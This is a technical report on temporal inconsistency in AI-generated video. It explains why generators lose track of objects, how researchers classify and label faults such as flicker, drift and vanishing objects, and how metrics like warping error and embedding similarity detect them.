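# Temporal inconsistency in AI-generated video: how objects and relations change implausibly between frames, and how to detect it

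## How generated video is made, and why it loses track of objects

AI-generated video is footage that a neural network produces from a text description, a still image or other footage. A single frame from a current generator can pass for a photograph, but the clip can still be inconsistent over time. For example, a dog's ear may change colour from one second to the next, or a cup may pass behind a vase and never reappear.

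Such a change is a temporal inconsistency, meaning a change between frames in an object, its identity or its relations that nothing in the scene, the camera or the editing explains. Each instance is a fault, with a type, a time span and a place in the picture. Two types are very common. Flicker is rapid back-and-forth change in texture, brightness or shape over a few frames. Drift is slow change that accumulates over seconds and leaves an object different. The cup behind the vase violates object permanence, the property that an object continues to exist, with the same identity, while out of sight.

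OpenAI's *Creating video from text*, which introduced the video generator Sora in 2024, includes some of its failures. One is a clip prompted with five gray wolf pups chasing each other on a gravel road, which OpenAI captioned, "Animals or people can spontaneously appear, especially in scenes containing many entities." A single frame of the pups looks normal, so a viewer has to count them from one moment to the next to find the fault.

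### From noise to frames

Most video generators whose workings are public use a diffusion transformer. The numbers involved are easiest to see in CogVideoX-2B, an open model that Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*.

Video generators typically work on a compressed version of the video. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses a video into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent representation, and a matching decoder turns that array back into pixels. CogVideoX-2B, for example, makes clips of 49 frames at 480 by 720 pixels. The first frame gets its own latent frame and each later group of four frames shares one, so 49 frames become 13. Each latent frame is a grid of 30 by 45 cells, so the generator works on 17,550 cells instead of about 17 million pixels. One cell typically represents a patch 16 pixels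 square over four frames.

Generation then begins with pure random noise in all 17,550 cells. The network estimates how much of each cell is noise, removes a little, and repeats; Nam and colleagues used 50 steps. At every step, the network processes all 13 latent frames together, guided by the text prompt. The decoder produces pictures only after the last step.

What ties the frames together is attention. For each cell the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one cell with the keys of all the others, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values according to those weights:

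$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query and key. Some of the weight goes to cells in the same frame, some to the words of the prompt, and some to cells in other frames. Attention to cells in other frames is called cross-frame attention, and it is the main way a pup's markings in the first frame can influence its markings in the ninth.

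Generating a whole clip at once limits its length, because the number of cells grows with the length of the video. To make longer videos, developers have the generator take the end of an existing clip as context and produce the next chunk. Sora could already generate whole clips or extend existing ones.

### No list of objects

This process doesn't include a list of the objects in the scene. A video game engine keeps one, with each object's position and speed. If a ball rolls behind a wall, its entry stays in memory and the engine draws it again when it emerges. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) attributes Sora's ability to keep space and objects consistent purely to scale, "without any explicit inductive biases for 3D, objects, etc."

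The psychologist Gary Marcus based his criticism of Sora on that absence in *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*. A physics engine updates the states of objects and then renders a view of them, whereas Sora predicted what pixels should look like, so people, animals and limbs blinked in and out of existence. Marcus concluded that Sora "absolutely fails" at object permanence. That is too strong given OpenAI's evidence that Sora "often, though not always" preserved people, animals and objects while they were hidden. OpenAI also overstated the result when its launch page said it had "solved" the problem of keeping a subject the same while out of view.

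Generators like Sora contain no explicit list of objects, but whether its absence causes the faults is a matter of argument. Testing this would require comparing two generators that differ only in whether they have such a list, and neither Marcus nor OpenAI did so. Even without a list, the network learns from data a way to connect a pup in one frame with the same pup in the next, which Nam and colleagues measured.

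### What DiffTrack measured

Their method, DiffTrack, uses the network's own queries and keys to track points. It compares the query of a point on an object in the first frame with the keys of every cell in a later frame, and takes the best-scoring cell as the match. Repeating this for each later frame gives a track, a record of where the point is over time. Nam and colleagues compared these tracks with the output of CoTracker, a point-tracking program, and counted a match as correct if it fell within 8 pixels of CoTracker's position. They did this for each of the model's 30 layers at each of the 50 denoising steps, on 50 clips of moving animals and 50 of static scenes with a moving camera.

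Correspondence was concentrated in a few combinations of layer and step. The 20 that scored best on accuracy, confidence and influence together all came from a single layer. On the animal clips, comparing queries and keys from layer 17 at the final step placed 63.5% of points within 8 pixels of their correct positions. Averaging the comparisons over all steps at that layer cut the figure to 15.3%, and averaging over all layers at that step cut it to 16.6%.

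Some of the other layers match a point in the first frame, with high confidence, to the same *position* in later frames, whatever now occupies it. This works for a parked car in a fixed shot but not for a running wolf pup. In still other layers the matching is good but has little effect, because about half the attention goes to the text prompt.

The same concentration appeared in the larger CogVideoX-5B and in HunyuanVideo, another open model. In an image-to-video version of CogVideoX-2B, matching fell off sharply in the late denoising steps, and average accuracy at tracking points in real footage was 16.4%, against 46.3% for the original. Nam and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning that rewards preserving the first frame and so produces little motion.

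So far this is correlation: good matching exists in certain layers. To see whether it matters, they intervened. At each step they ran the network a second time with cross-frame attention set to zero in layers 13, 17 and 21, which simulates a model whose frames have come apart, and then steered the output away from that result:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon + s\,(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon})$$

where $\epsilon$ is the normal noise estimate, $\hat{\epsilon}$ the damaged one and $s$ the strength of the push. Twenty-five people compared pairs of clips. For the 2B model they preferred the steered version on overall quality 87% of the time and on motion 85%. For the 5B model the figures were 61% and 59%.

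This is the best evidence that cross-frame attention keeps video consistent, but it is incomplete. The steering also improved the look of individual frames, so the raters' preference was not for consistency alone. An automatic score for whether the subject stays the same rose only from 0.928 to 0.931 on the 2B model. Human annotators had picked the clips in the tracking analysis for being consistent, so DiffTrack shows how matching works when a video comes out well. It did not test whether a particular pup vanished because its match failed, though that is a natural guess.

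### Flicker, drift and the seams between chunks

The same measurements suggest some possible causes of flicker but don't confirm any. One is compression. When Nam and colleagues passed footage through the autoencoder at its usual ratio of four video frames to one latent frame, the reconstructed frames were somewhat blurred. With one latent frame per video frame, they were almost perfect. The decoder has to fill in what the latent lacks, and it may do so differently from one group of frames to the next.

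The end of the denoising process may also contribute. In the last steps, as the network refines fine detail, attention between frames dips slightly and attention within each frame rises, so texture may settle when frames influence each other less. The matching between frames is also coarse. On real footage, 84% of DiffTrack's points landed within 16 pixels of the true position and only 5% within one pixel, partly because of the 30-by-45 grid. Matching this coarse can keep a face in place while the weave of a jacket shifts. All three explanations are conjecture.

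Part of the explanation for drift follows almost logically from how much earlier video the generator receives. Suppose a woman's red scarf is out of view for the last two seconds of a chunk. If the generator receives only the final second when it makes the next chunk, its input contains no trace of the scarf unless the prompt mentions it. If it receives the last ten seconds, it can copy the scarf from the earlier frames. Google announced in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* that its model could use up to 10 seconds of earlier video, where previous models had used only the last second. The model extends clips in 10-second steps to a total of 40 seconds. Google credited the longer context with better visual consistency, which fits this reasoning, though it provided no measurement to support the claim.

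The more common explanation for drift is that errors accumulate. Each chunk starts from generated frames, so if a nose has become slightly longer, the next chunk starts with the longer nose. OpenAI did report incoherence that developed in Sora's long samples, which fits this explanation, though other causes would produce it too. The closest thing to an experiment comes from a different task, point tracking. Nam and colleagues used CogVideoX-2B to track points through long real videos in chunks, and average accuracy rose from 32.3% to 44.6% when they put the video's first frame into every chunk. Direct access to the first frame helps the network find the same point again, but tracking real footage cannot show how fast an object's identity decays when a generator works from its own output.

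### Generators in late 2026

The most visible progress since Sora's launch is that models can now generate longer clips in one pass, without extending them afterward. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) covered in July, generates 30 seconds at once. That is double the previous limit, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, and the clip can hold several connected shots. Yang (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, reported that MAGI-2, released on 25 November by the Chinese company Sand.ai, also reaches 30 seconds. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash raised its limit from 10 seconds to 15, and Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, also advertised stronger consistency. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, quotes the company promising "less visual drift or morphing" across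 motion and camera transitions.

Developers were still reporting problems with consistency in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the May model card for the first version, lists complete consistency throughout edits and scenes with complex motion among the remaining challenges. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's April report on the predecessor of 2.5, says the model "remains imperfect". According to DeepLearning.AI's article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance named stability of detail and consistency among multiple subjects as weak points. Having many subjects at once was also the problem with the wolf pups. Both companies have since replaced these versions, and promotional pages for the new ones are unlikely to show failures.

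It is also unclear how far the mechanics of CogVideoX apply to Omni, because Google DeepMind discloses little about Omni's design beyond calling it a transformer that handles text, images, video and audio. The only way to know whether a current clip is consistent is to examine it.

### Tools for examining a clip

Most methods for detecting inconsistency draw on a small set of tools. *Optical flow* estimates where each pixel moves in the next frame. If flow predicts that a patch of fur moves ten pixels to the left and the pixels there look different, something has changed that motion does not explain. A *segmentation mask* marks which pixels belong to one object, so a program can compare the pup across frames without including the grass behind it.

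An *embedding* is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or region, so that similar content gives similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. The subject score that barely changed in the steering experiment is a similarity of this kind. A frozen video would score very high, so Nam and colleagues also used optical flow to check how much the clips moved.

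A *multimodal language model* is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input. A user can show it a clip and ask in plain words whether the number of pups changes.

To judge any of these as a detector, researchers count its hits and misses. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of the real cases that it catches. F1 combines them:

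$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a set of clips contains 80 faults, and a tool raises 50 alarms, 40 of them correct. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a tool cannot score well by flagging everything.

### Finding a fault and finding the origin

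Detection can mean fault detection or provenance detection, which people often confuse. Fault detection finds implausible changes in a video, whatever its origin, and should report the type, time and place of each one ("a sixth pup appears at second three, lower left"). Provenance detection determines whether a video was recorded or generated, and gives one verdict on the whole clip.

Visible faults are only weak evidence of whether a video was generated, because a good generated clip may have none, and a hidden cut, heavy file compression or a dropped frame can create what looks like one in a camera recording. Other evidence of a video's origin does not depend on faults. Google DeepMind embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in Omni's output. In 2024 OpenAI was building a classifier to recognise Sora's videos and planned to attach C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin. *Detecting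 AI-Generated Video* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 221 works, places inconsistency over time in only one of four layers of evidence. The others are traces within single frames, mismatches between picture, sound and text, and conflicts with knowledge about the world.

Labels for provenance and labels for faults are also obtained differently. A researcher who generates a clip knows its origin without watching it, so large provenance datasets are easy to build. To label the clip's faults, someone has to watch it, and two viewers may disagree.

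Provenance scores need care because precision depends on how common generated video is in the material. Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated clips and wrongly flags 5% of recorded ones. Its precision is about 95% on a test set that is half generated, but only about 15% on a feed where one clip in a hundred is generated, so most of the clips it flags in that feed are real.

Hou and colleagues would ask whether the events in a video happened, rather than where the video came from. A video's origin doesn't settle this, because a camera can record a staged event and a generator can illustrate a true one.

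## Deciding what counts as a fault, and labelling it

Since 2024, researchers have published many lists of faults to look for in a clip. Each list has five to thirty types of fault, and the lists classify the same events differently. The working classification below has seven types and draws on two of these lists.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sora Detector*, listed nine types of implausible change, which they call dynamic hallucinations. Their tool, SoraDetector, turns a video into a graph of its objects and searches the graph for these changes. They treat faults visible in a single frame, and videos that do not match their prompt, as separate problems. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Skyra*, drew up a longer list to train Skyra, a multimodal language model that detects generated video. The list has 23 types in two groups: low-level traces, such as odd textures and colours,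 and violations of laws, such as objects that vanish.

| Type | Example | Chu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance or disappearance | A runner vanishes in the middle of a race | Implausible appearance or disappearance | Abnormal appearance; abnormal disappearance |
| Change of identity | A chair that someone is turning ends up a different colour | No type | Person identity; object identity |
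| Shape distortion | A person's body suddenly grows and shrinks | Implausible transform | Shape distortion |
| Merging or splitting | Three people become two as they move | Implausible fusion (merging only) | Merging; splitting |
| Penetration | A barbell passes through the lifter's head | Clipping; implausible penetration | Rigid-body crossing |
| Wrong or missing interaction | Milk spills onto a table and leaves no trace | Physical interaction error; logical interaction error | General interaction anomaly; violation of causality |
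| Texture jitter | The weave of a jacket crawls while its wearer sits still | No type | Texture jittering |

The biggest disagreement is over identity. An annotator using the list from Chu and colleagues has to label one face turning into another as either "implausible transform", which they illustrate with a solid turning into a fluid, or "other". Their list also omits texture jitter. Li and colleagues include it, but among the low-level traces, because a crawling texture breaks no physical law. It belongs in this report because it is still a temporal inconsistency.

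Other differences are about where one type of fault ends and another begins. SoraDetector separates clipping, where the outlines of two objects overlap in a way their positions do not allow, from penetration, where one object goes through another. The two are hard to tell apart in a flat picture, and Skyra has one type for both. Skyra puts a missing collision under interaction and the missing milk under causality, though in both cases something should have had an effect and did not.

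Skyra's list also mixes faults across frames with faults inside one. A hand with six fingers and a runner who vanishes are both listed as violations of laws. The two kinds can be separated by whether a single frame is enough to show the problem. A hand that has six fingers throughout is badly drawn but consistent, while a hand that grows a sixth finger two seconds into the video is temporally inconsistent.

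Both lists have types for implausible movement, which the seven types cover only in part. A glass that slides across a table untouched counts as a wrong interaction, because its motion has no cause. Legs that glide sideways as a man walks are a real defect, but none of the seven types covers them, because he remains the same man with the same legs. Drift is missing from the table because it describes how fast something changes. A slow change is labelled by what changes, so a nose that lengthens over ten seconds is a shape distortion, and a face that becomes someone else's over the same time is a change of identity.

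Some faults fit two types. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, had experts label 3,318 generated clips, and the experts sometimes struggled to tell merging from disappearance. In a clip described in *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, two footballs become one and then two again, which could be either fault. The annotator can usually tell which it is from the frames just before the count drops. If the outlines touch and the remaining ball has parts of both, the balls merged. If grass fills the place where one ball was, that ball disappeared. If the frames do not show which happened, the annotator can record both types, as *Artifact-Bench* allows.

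### How often each type occurs

Li and colleagues report that object inconsistency (appearance, disappearance, identity and shape) made up 28.1% of the faults Skyra flagged in its test videos, and shape distortion alone made up 15.2%. Interaction inconsistency (merging, splitting, penetration and other contact errors) accounted for 10.0% and low-level traces for 17.2%. Much of the remainder was garbled text and malformed bodies, which are often visible in a single frame. The seven types in the table add up to about 48%.

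These percentages are Skyra's detections, not the true frequencies of faults. Skyra detects the kinds of fault it was trained to find, and a type it often misses will look rare. It is also unclear which videos the percentages come from, because Li and colleagues give the same figures for the human labels in their training data. The two sets match to the decimal, even in the 11.2% total for texture anomalies, which looks like an error because its parts in the training data add up to 10.2%. A detector running on different videos would not reproduce its training labels so exactly, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

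Human labels would not give true frequencies either. In *DAVID-XR1*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2025) labelled 416 clips from 15 generators using six fault types. Texture jitter received 300 of the 1,562 labels, or 19%, compared with 3.1% in Skyra's figures. The two sets differ in both generators and resolution. Skyra's clips are only 256 pixels on the short side, which may hide fine texture, while DAVID-XR1's go up to full HD.

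### Changes that look like faults

Before labelling a fault, an annotator has to rule out the ordinary explanations for the change. Six of them come up constantly.

Occlusion is the most common reason for an object to vanish. A labeller can check for it by looking at what now occupies the object's last position. If something nearer the camera covers the spot, the object is hidden and there is nothing to label yet. The disappearance becomes a fault if the whole hidden area comes back into view without the object, or if the object comes back changed. If the cover never moves, the label should be "cannot tell".

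An object can also leave the frame because it moves or because the camera turns. Its path should then continue to the edge of the picture at roughly the same speed as before. A car that vanishes well short of the edge is a fault. Changes that happen out of frame are weaker evidence, because a man can take off his hat while the camera is elsewhere, but it is still a fault if he returns with a different face.

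A cut replaces the whole picture from one frame to the next, so annotators should mark the cuts first and then look for faults within each shot. This matters more now that generators such as Seedance 2.5 produce several shots in one clip. Positions, lighting and the number of people in view can change across a cut without being faults. A person who appears in both shots should still have the same face, and the same clothes unless the story has moved on. Tang and colleagues classify errors in this consistency separately, as cross-shot coherence.

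Motion blur smears an object along its direction of travel and clears when the object slows down. To tell it from a fault, an annotator can compare the last sharp frame before the blur with the first sharp frame after it. If a waving hand has the same five fingers in both, blur explains any changes in between. Blur on something that is barely moving is a fault. Fu and colleagues give the example of a face that loses definition in the middle of a conversation.

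Compression is harder to rule out because it can resemble texture jitter. Ding and colleagues define jitter as rapid flickering or drifting of surface texture, seen as grid-like noise, ripples like heat haze or crawling patterns. They exclude compression damage and uniform blur, but compression works in blocks and can also leave a grid. The safest test is to compress a camera recording of a similar surface with the same settings. If the recorded texture crawls too, compression explains the crawling.

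Finally, the user may have requested the change in the prompt. If a user asks for a pumpkin to turn into a carriage, that transformation is not a fault, but a horse vanishing during it is. The rule is to excuse only the change specified in the prompt, and only for the object specified there. Chu and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only videos whose prompts are consistent with real-world physics and logic.

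Annotators often have no prompt, in which case the clip's style is the best guide to what counts as a fault. Ding and colleagues first decide whether a generated clip looks more like camera footage or like hand-crafted material, such as animation, film effects or a video game. For hand-crafted material, they apply a looser standard to movement, space and lighting, but keep the normal standard for objects that change, textures that jitter and things that fuse on contact.

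Test sets often leave out these difficult cases. *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excluded real videos with heavy occlusion, frequent cuts or post-production effects from its benchmark. A low false-alarm rate on such a set is a poor guide to how a detector will do on edited footage.

### What a label should contain

Besides the type, time span and place, a useful label has a written reason and, ideally, a matched real clip for comparison. The Skyra protocol includes all five. Li and colleagues had language models describe real videos and used the descriptions as prompts, so most generated clips had a real counterpart with similar content. They showed the two side by side, in sync, to 25 trained annotators. For each fault, the annotator chose a type, marked the start and end times, drew a box and wrote an explanation, then marked the corresponding region of the real clip and explained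 why it looked normal. The comparison helps to show that the fault comes from the generator and not from compression.

One pair in their data shows someone assembling small mechanical parts. The generated clip has three labelled faults in under four seconds. A part warps in the first quarter of a second, two parts blend together as they touch, and then a part changes colour. The label for the colour change, in plain words, is:

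- *Type:* change of identity, of an object
- *Time:* 3.30 to 3.61 seconds
- *Place:* a box from 30% to 40% of the picture's width and from 40% to 60% of its height
- *Reason:* the part in the person's hand was gold and turns black and silver, with no outside cause
- *Matched real clip:* the part in the hand stays gold throughout

This is a good label, but its reason should explain why a reflection does not account for the change, since shiny metal can look black when it turns away from a lamp. The time span is also ambiguous. The part may have turned gold again at 3.61 seconds, or it may have stayed black and silver and the annotator marked only the moment of change.

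That ambiguity affects whole datasets. *Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Verus-Bench, a benchmark with 326 faults in 96 generated clips. About two thirds of the faults last no more than 17.5% of the clip, which is under a second in a five-second clip. Zhang and colleagues also measured a sample of the labels from Fu and colleagues, in which a third of the faults cover more than 98% of the clip. Some of this difference arises because Zhang and colleagues looked for brief, subtle faults, and some probably comes from how annotators marked the end of a fault.

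Suppose a third arm appears at 1.0 seconds and stays until the end of a five-second clip. One annotator marks only the change, from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, and another marks the whole time the arm is visible, from 1.0 to 5.0. Their spans overlap by only 7.5%, though both marked the same fault with the same start time. A label should therefore record when the change starts, when it ends and whether the error remains afterwards.

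Datasets also mark the location of a fault in different ways. Zhang and colleagues provide a box for every affected frame. In *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers drew boxes in a first and last frame, and software filled in the frames between. This saves time but can miss an object that swerves. *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) marks the exact pixels in 3,254 clips. Annotators clicked on a faulty region, the segmentation program SAM 2 turned the clicks into a mask and carried it through the later frames, and the annotators corrected the result. For a thin object like a bicycle spoke, a mask is better than a box, which would contain mostly background.

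Four of the datasets count their labels in a way that allows a comparison:

| Dataset | Generated clips | Labels | Labels per clip | How annotators marked the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 416 | 1,562 | 3.8 | Clicks that SAM 2 can turn into a mask |
| Fu and colleagues | 3,318 | 4,334 | 1.3 | Boxes |
| Kang and colleagues | 16,356 | 16,451 | 1.0 | Boxes, optional |
| Zhang and colleagues | 96 | 326 | 3.4 | A box in each affected frame |

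The number of labels per clip doesn't measure how good the generators were. The clips in Verus-Bench come from recent, high-quality generators, yet they have over three times as many labels each as the older clips in GeneVA. GeneVA's crowd workers chose from five broad types and could report at most five faults per clip, a limit meant to keep them to what a typical viewer would notice. Verus-Bench's annotators went through the clips frame by frame. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the experts who worked for Fu and colleagues also went frame by frame and averaged 1.3 labels per clip.

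Written reasons take the most time, and annotators often skip them. Only 62.7% of the labels in the dataset from Fu and colleagues have one. Reasons are still worth writing, because they let a second person check why the annotator chose a fault type instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

Recording what looked normal also helps. Zhang and colleagues' training data contains 24,359 checks that found nothing wrong and 11,745 that found a fault. They included the normal checks so that a model would not learn to report a fault in answer to every question about a video. An entry such as "hands checked, normal" also lets a human team tell a clip without faults from one that nobody inspected closely.

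### How far annotators agree

Most of these projects describe how they settled disagreements but not how often annotators disagreed. Fu and colleagues used a majority vote for ambiguous cases and had one or two more people review every clip. In 6.0% of the clips, the annotators could not tell whether the video was generated. Tang and colleagues accepted a label only if three annotators agreed, and otherwise sent the clip to two more.

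Zou and colleagues had seven annotators answer yes or no to 15 questions about each clip, such as whether its movement is continuous, with the option of "not applicable". They then calculated a margin:

$$m = \frac{|n_{\text{yes}} - n_{\text{no}}|}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

If $m$ was above 0.20, the majority answer became the label. Otherwise, two experts reviewed the clip again. With seven votes, a five-to-two split gives $m = 0.43$, so the majority answer is kept, while a four-to-three split gives $m = 0.14$, so the experts review the clip.

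The best evidence on how well people can name a fault comes from Tang and colleagues, who asked four human experts to take the benchmark. The experts scored 80.3% when picking all the correct fault types for each clip from six options, and 93.6% when judging whether a video was real or generated. They therefore disagreed with the fault labels about one time in five, even though they had few options and the labels had passed several rounds of review.

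A raw agreement rate can mislead when faults are rare. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) covers robot-control models that generate video forecasts of a task. Two annotators, apparently both AI models, independently labelled 864 of these forecasts. They agreed 97.7% of the time on whether an object was missing, which sounds excellent. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

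Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For missing objects it was 0.000. This would happen if one annotator flagged 20 of the 864 forecasts and the other flagged none. They would agree on 844 forecasts, or 97.7%, but never on a missing object. The same two annotators agreed only 59.1% of the time on which object was moving, but kappa was 0.398 because chance would produce much less agreement on that question.

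These numbers don't measure agreement between people, but kappa is calculated the same way for human labellers. A labelling team should have two people label the same clips independently, then calculate kappa for each type of fault. The shared clips should include plenty of faults of every type, because with only 20 missing objects among 864 clips, a few changed answers would shift kappa a great deal.

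## Measuring change between frames from pixels, features and depth

Software can look for faults by measuring how much one frame differs from another and checking whether motion accounts for the difference. Common measures compare pixels, embeddings or estimated depth, and each misses some kinds of fault. Their results also depend on which frames the program compares.

### Choosing the frames

Many tools look at only a sample of frames. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, a set of tests for video generators, took 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip to check whether the person in it performed the right action. If a program examines every $k$-th frame, a fault that lasts $L$ frames falls in the sample with a probability of about

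$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{k}\right)$$

*Fluid-Gen-Zero* (2026), a method for adding physics to an existing generator, requests at most 81 frames in one pass. In an 81-frame clip, 16 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, are about 5.3 frames apart. A two-frame fault can start at any of 80 frames, and 30 of those starts put one of its frames in the sample, so the sample includes part of the fault 37.5% of the time. A six-frame fault always has at least one frame in the sample.

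Sampling can also hide a fault that lasts the whole clip. For example, the weave of a jacket might alternate between two patterns from frame to frame. A program that examines every sixth frame gets the same pattern each time and measures no change. Detecting flicker therefore requires comparing adjacent frames. Wider gaps also make pixels harder to match, because objects move further between the frames. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) uses motion between frames to distinguish generated video from recorded video. It reports a detection score that fell from 0.84 at 30 frames per second to 0.50 at 10, as average motion between compared frames rose from 10 pixels to 29.

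Detecting drift requires comparing distant frames. Suppose a face changes so that its embedding turns by one degree per frame, always in the same direction. The cosine similarity between adjacent frames is 0.9998, which looks like no change, but between the first frame and the 81st, the angle is 80 degrees and the similarity is 0.17.

An 81-frame video has 3,240 possible pairs of frames, but comparing each frame with the one before it and with the first takes 159 comparisons. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) used these previous-frame and first-frame pairs to train a network that removes flicker, and *Blind Video Temporal Consistency via Deep Video Prior* (2020) used them to measure the result.

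The first frame becomes a poor reference in a long video because the camera may have left the original scene. *Orbia* (2026), a benchmark for whether generated videos form a consistent 3D world, scores each five-second window separately and averages how far the later windows fall below the first, counting any improvement as zero. If four windows score 90, 85, 92 and 70, the drops are 5, 0 and 20, and the average is 8.3.

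### Finding the cuts first

An undetected cut spoils every later comparison with the first frame. Suppose frames in the same shot have a similarity of 0.95, frames on opposite sides of a cut have a similarity of 0.3, and the cut falls halfway through an 81-frame clip. The average similarity to the previous frame drops only from 0.95 to 0.94, because one comparison in 80 crosses the cut. The average similarity to the first frame drops to about 0.63, because half of the comparisons cross it. A program that doesn't detect the cut would wrongly report severe drift.

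Like an annotator, a program should therefore find the cuts first. *HoloCine* (2025), which generates multi-shot films, does this with TransNet V2, a network trained to locate cuts, and then measures consistency inside each shot. The network can mistake other sudden changes for cuts, so *LynnReal-Omni* (2026) adds a second check when preparing training footage. It sets the network's threshold low, at 0.1, to collect nearly every possible cut. It then compares colour, brightness, white pixels and edges on both sides of each candidate, and rejects it if a flash, a shaking camera, a fast pan or a passing object explains the change.

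Generators also produce cuts and dissolves that nobody requested, which are themselves faults. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) reports that a powerful multimodal language model could not detect them reliably. The paper instead used a small classifier trained on real clips edited to include a fade or hard cut between two clips, or a sideways jump within one scene. A fault detector should therefore report each cut as well as splitting the video there, so that someone can check it against the prompt.

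### Warping error

Subtracting one frame from the next shows where pixels changed, but a moving camera changes nearly all of them. Warping error removes the part of the change that motion explains. The calculation in *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* has five steps:

1. Estimate the optical flow from frame $t$ to the next frame.
2. Use the flow to warp the next frame back onto frame $t$, so that every moving pixel returns to its earlier position.
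3. Mask the pixels that have no counterpart because something covers them or they have left the picture.
4. Average the squared difference over the remaining pixels.
5. Repeat for every pair of adjacent frames and average the results.

For one pair, the error is

$$E(V_t, V_{t+1}) = \frac{\sum_i M_t^{(i)} \left\lVert V_t^{(i)} - \hat V_{t+1}^{(i)} \right\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i M_t^{(i)}}$$

where $V_t^{(i)}$ is the colour of pixel $i$ in frame $t$, $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the warped next frame, and $M_t^{(i)}$ is 1 for pixels that count and 0 for masked ones. *High-speed Imaging through Turbulence with Event-based Light Fields* (2026) builds the mask by running the flow in both directions. If a pixel follows the flow forward and then back and doesn't return to its starting point, the match is unreliable and the pixel drops out.

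Some benchmarks convert the error to a score between 0 and 1. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memobench*, a benchmark for objects that leave the picture and return, average the absolute difference $e$ instead of the squared one and use $\exp(-e/0.15)$. With pixel values that run from 0 to 1, this gives:

| Average difference $e$ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 |
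| 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 |

The constant 0.15 is a choice, and scores from tools that use different constants are not comparable. With 0.075, for example, a difference of 0.05 would score 0.51.

Averaging can hide a fault that is small or brief. Suppose a jacket fills 5% of the picture and its pixels flicker by 0.2, which is easy to see. The average difference for the pair of frames is 0.01, and the score is 0.94. If the flicker lasts for only four of the clip's 80 pairs, the average difference for the clip falls to 0.0005 and the score rises to 0.997. A fault detector should therefore keep the map of differences for each pair and look for the largest values.

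Warping error also misses some faults. A nose that lengthens smoothly produces a smooth optical flow, so the warp undoes the growth as if it were ordinary movement. The mask excludes areas that have just come into view from behind an object, so the error can miss an object that changed while it was hidden. Blur lowers the error too, and *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* notes that an extremely blurred video can be very stable. The error can also rise when there is no fault, such as when someone in the video switches on a lamp.

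A simpler way to measure flicker alone is to compare only pixels that should stay the same. VBench does this by prompting for motionless scenes and discarding any clip in which optical flow detects movement. It takes the average difference between adjacent frames on a 0 to 255 brightness scale and converts it to a percentage, where higher means less flicker. The four generators in the original test scored between 97.6% and 98.3%, or average differences of about 4 to 6 brightness levels, and scores this close are hard to interpret without watching the clips.

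Newer tools apply the same idea to clips with movement. *PVBench* (2026) measures flicker only in the static regions of adjacent frames. *FluentAvatar* (2025), which animates talking heads, removes the person with a segmentation network and measures flicker only in the background, because moving lips would otherwise count as flicker. This measure therefore can't detect flicker on the face.

### Similarity of embeddings

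Embeddings help with changes of identity, where the pixels may change smoothly but the object becomes something else. VBench measures the consistency of the main subject with DINO, an image network that learned without labels. Its features differ between two cows as well as between a cow and a horse, which makes it sensitive to identity. If $d_t$ is the embedding of frame $t$, scaled to length one, the score for a clip of $T$ frames is

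$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{1}{2}\left(d_1 \cdot d_t + d_{t-1}\cdot d_t\right)$$

The first term is the similarity to the first frame, and the second is the similarity to the previous frame. The background score has the same form but uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

The face that turns by one degree per frame shows why the first term matters. Over 81 frames, its similarity to the previous frame stays at 0.9998, but its similarity to the first frame averages 0.70, so $S$ is 0.85. PVBench compares the subject only between adjacent frames, so it would give this face an almost perfect score. A brief fault, however, barely lowers $S$. If one frame in the middle of an otherwise constant clip has a similarity of 0.5 to all the others, $S$ falls by less than 0.01.

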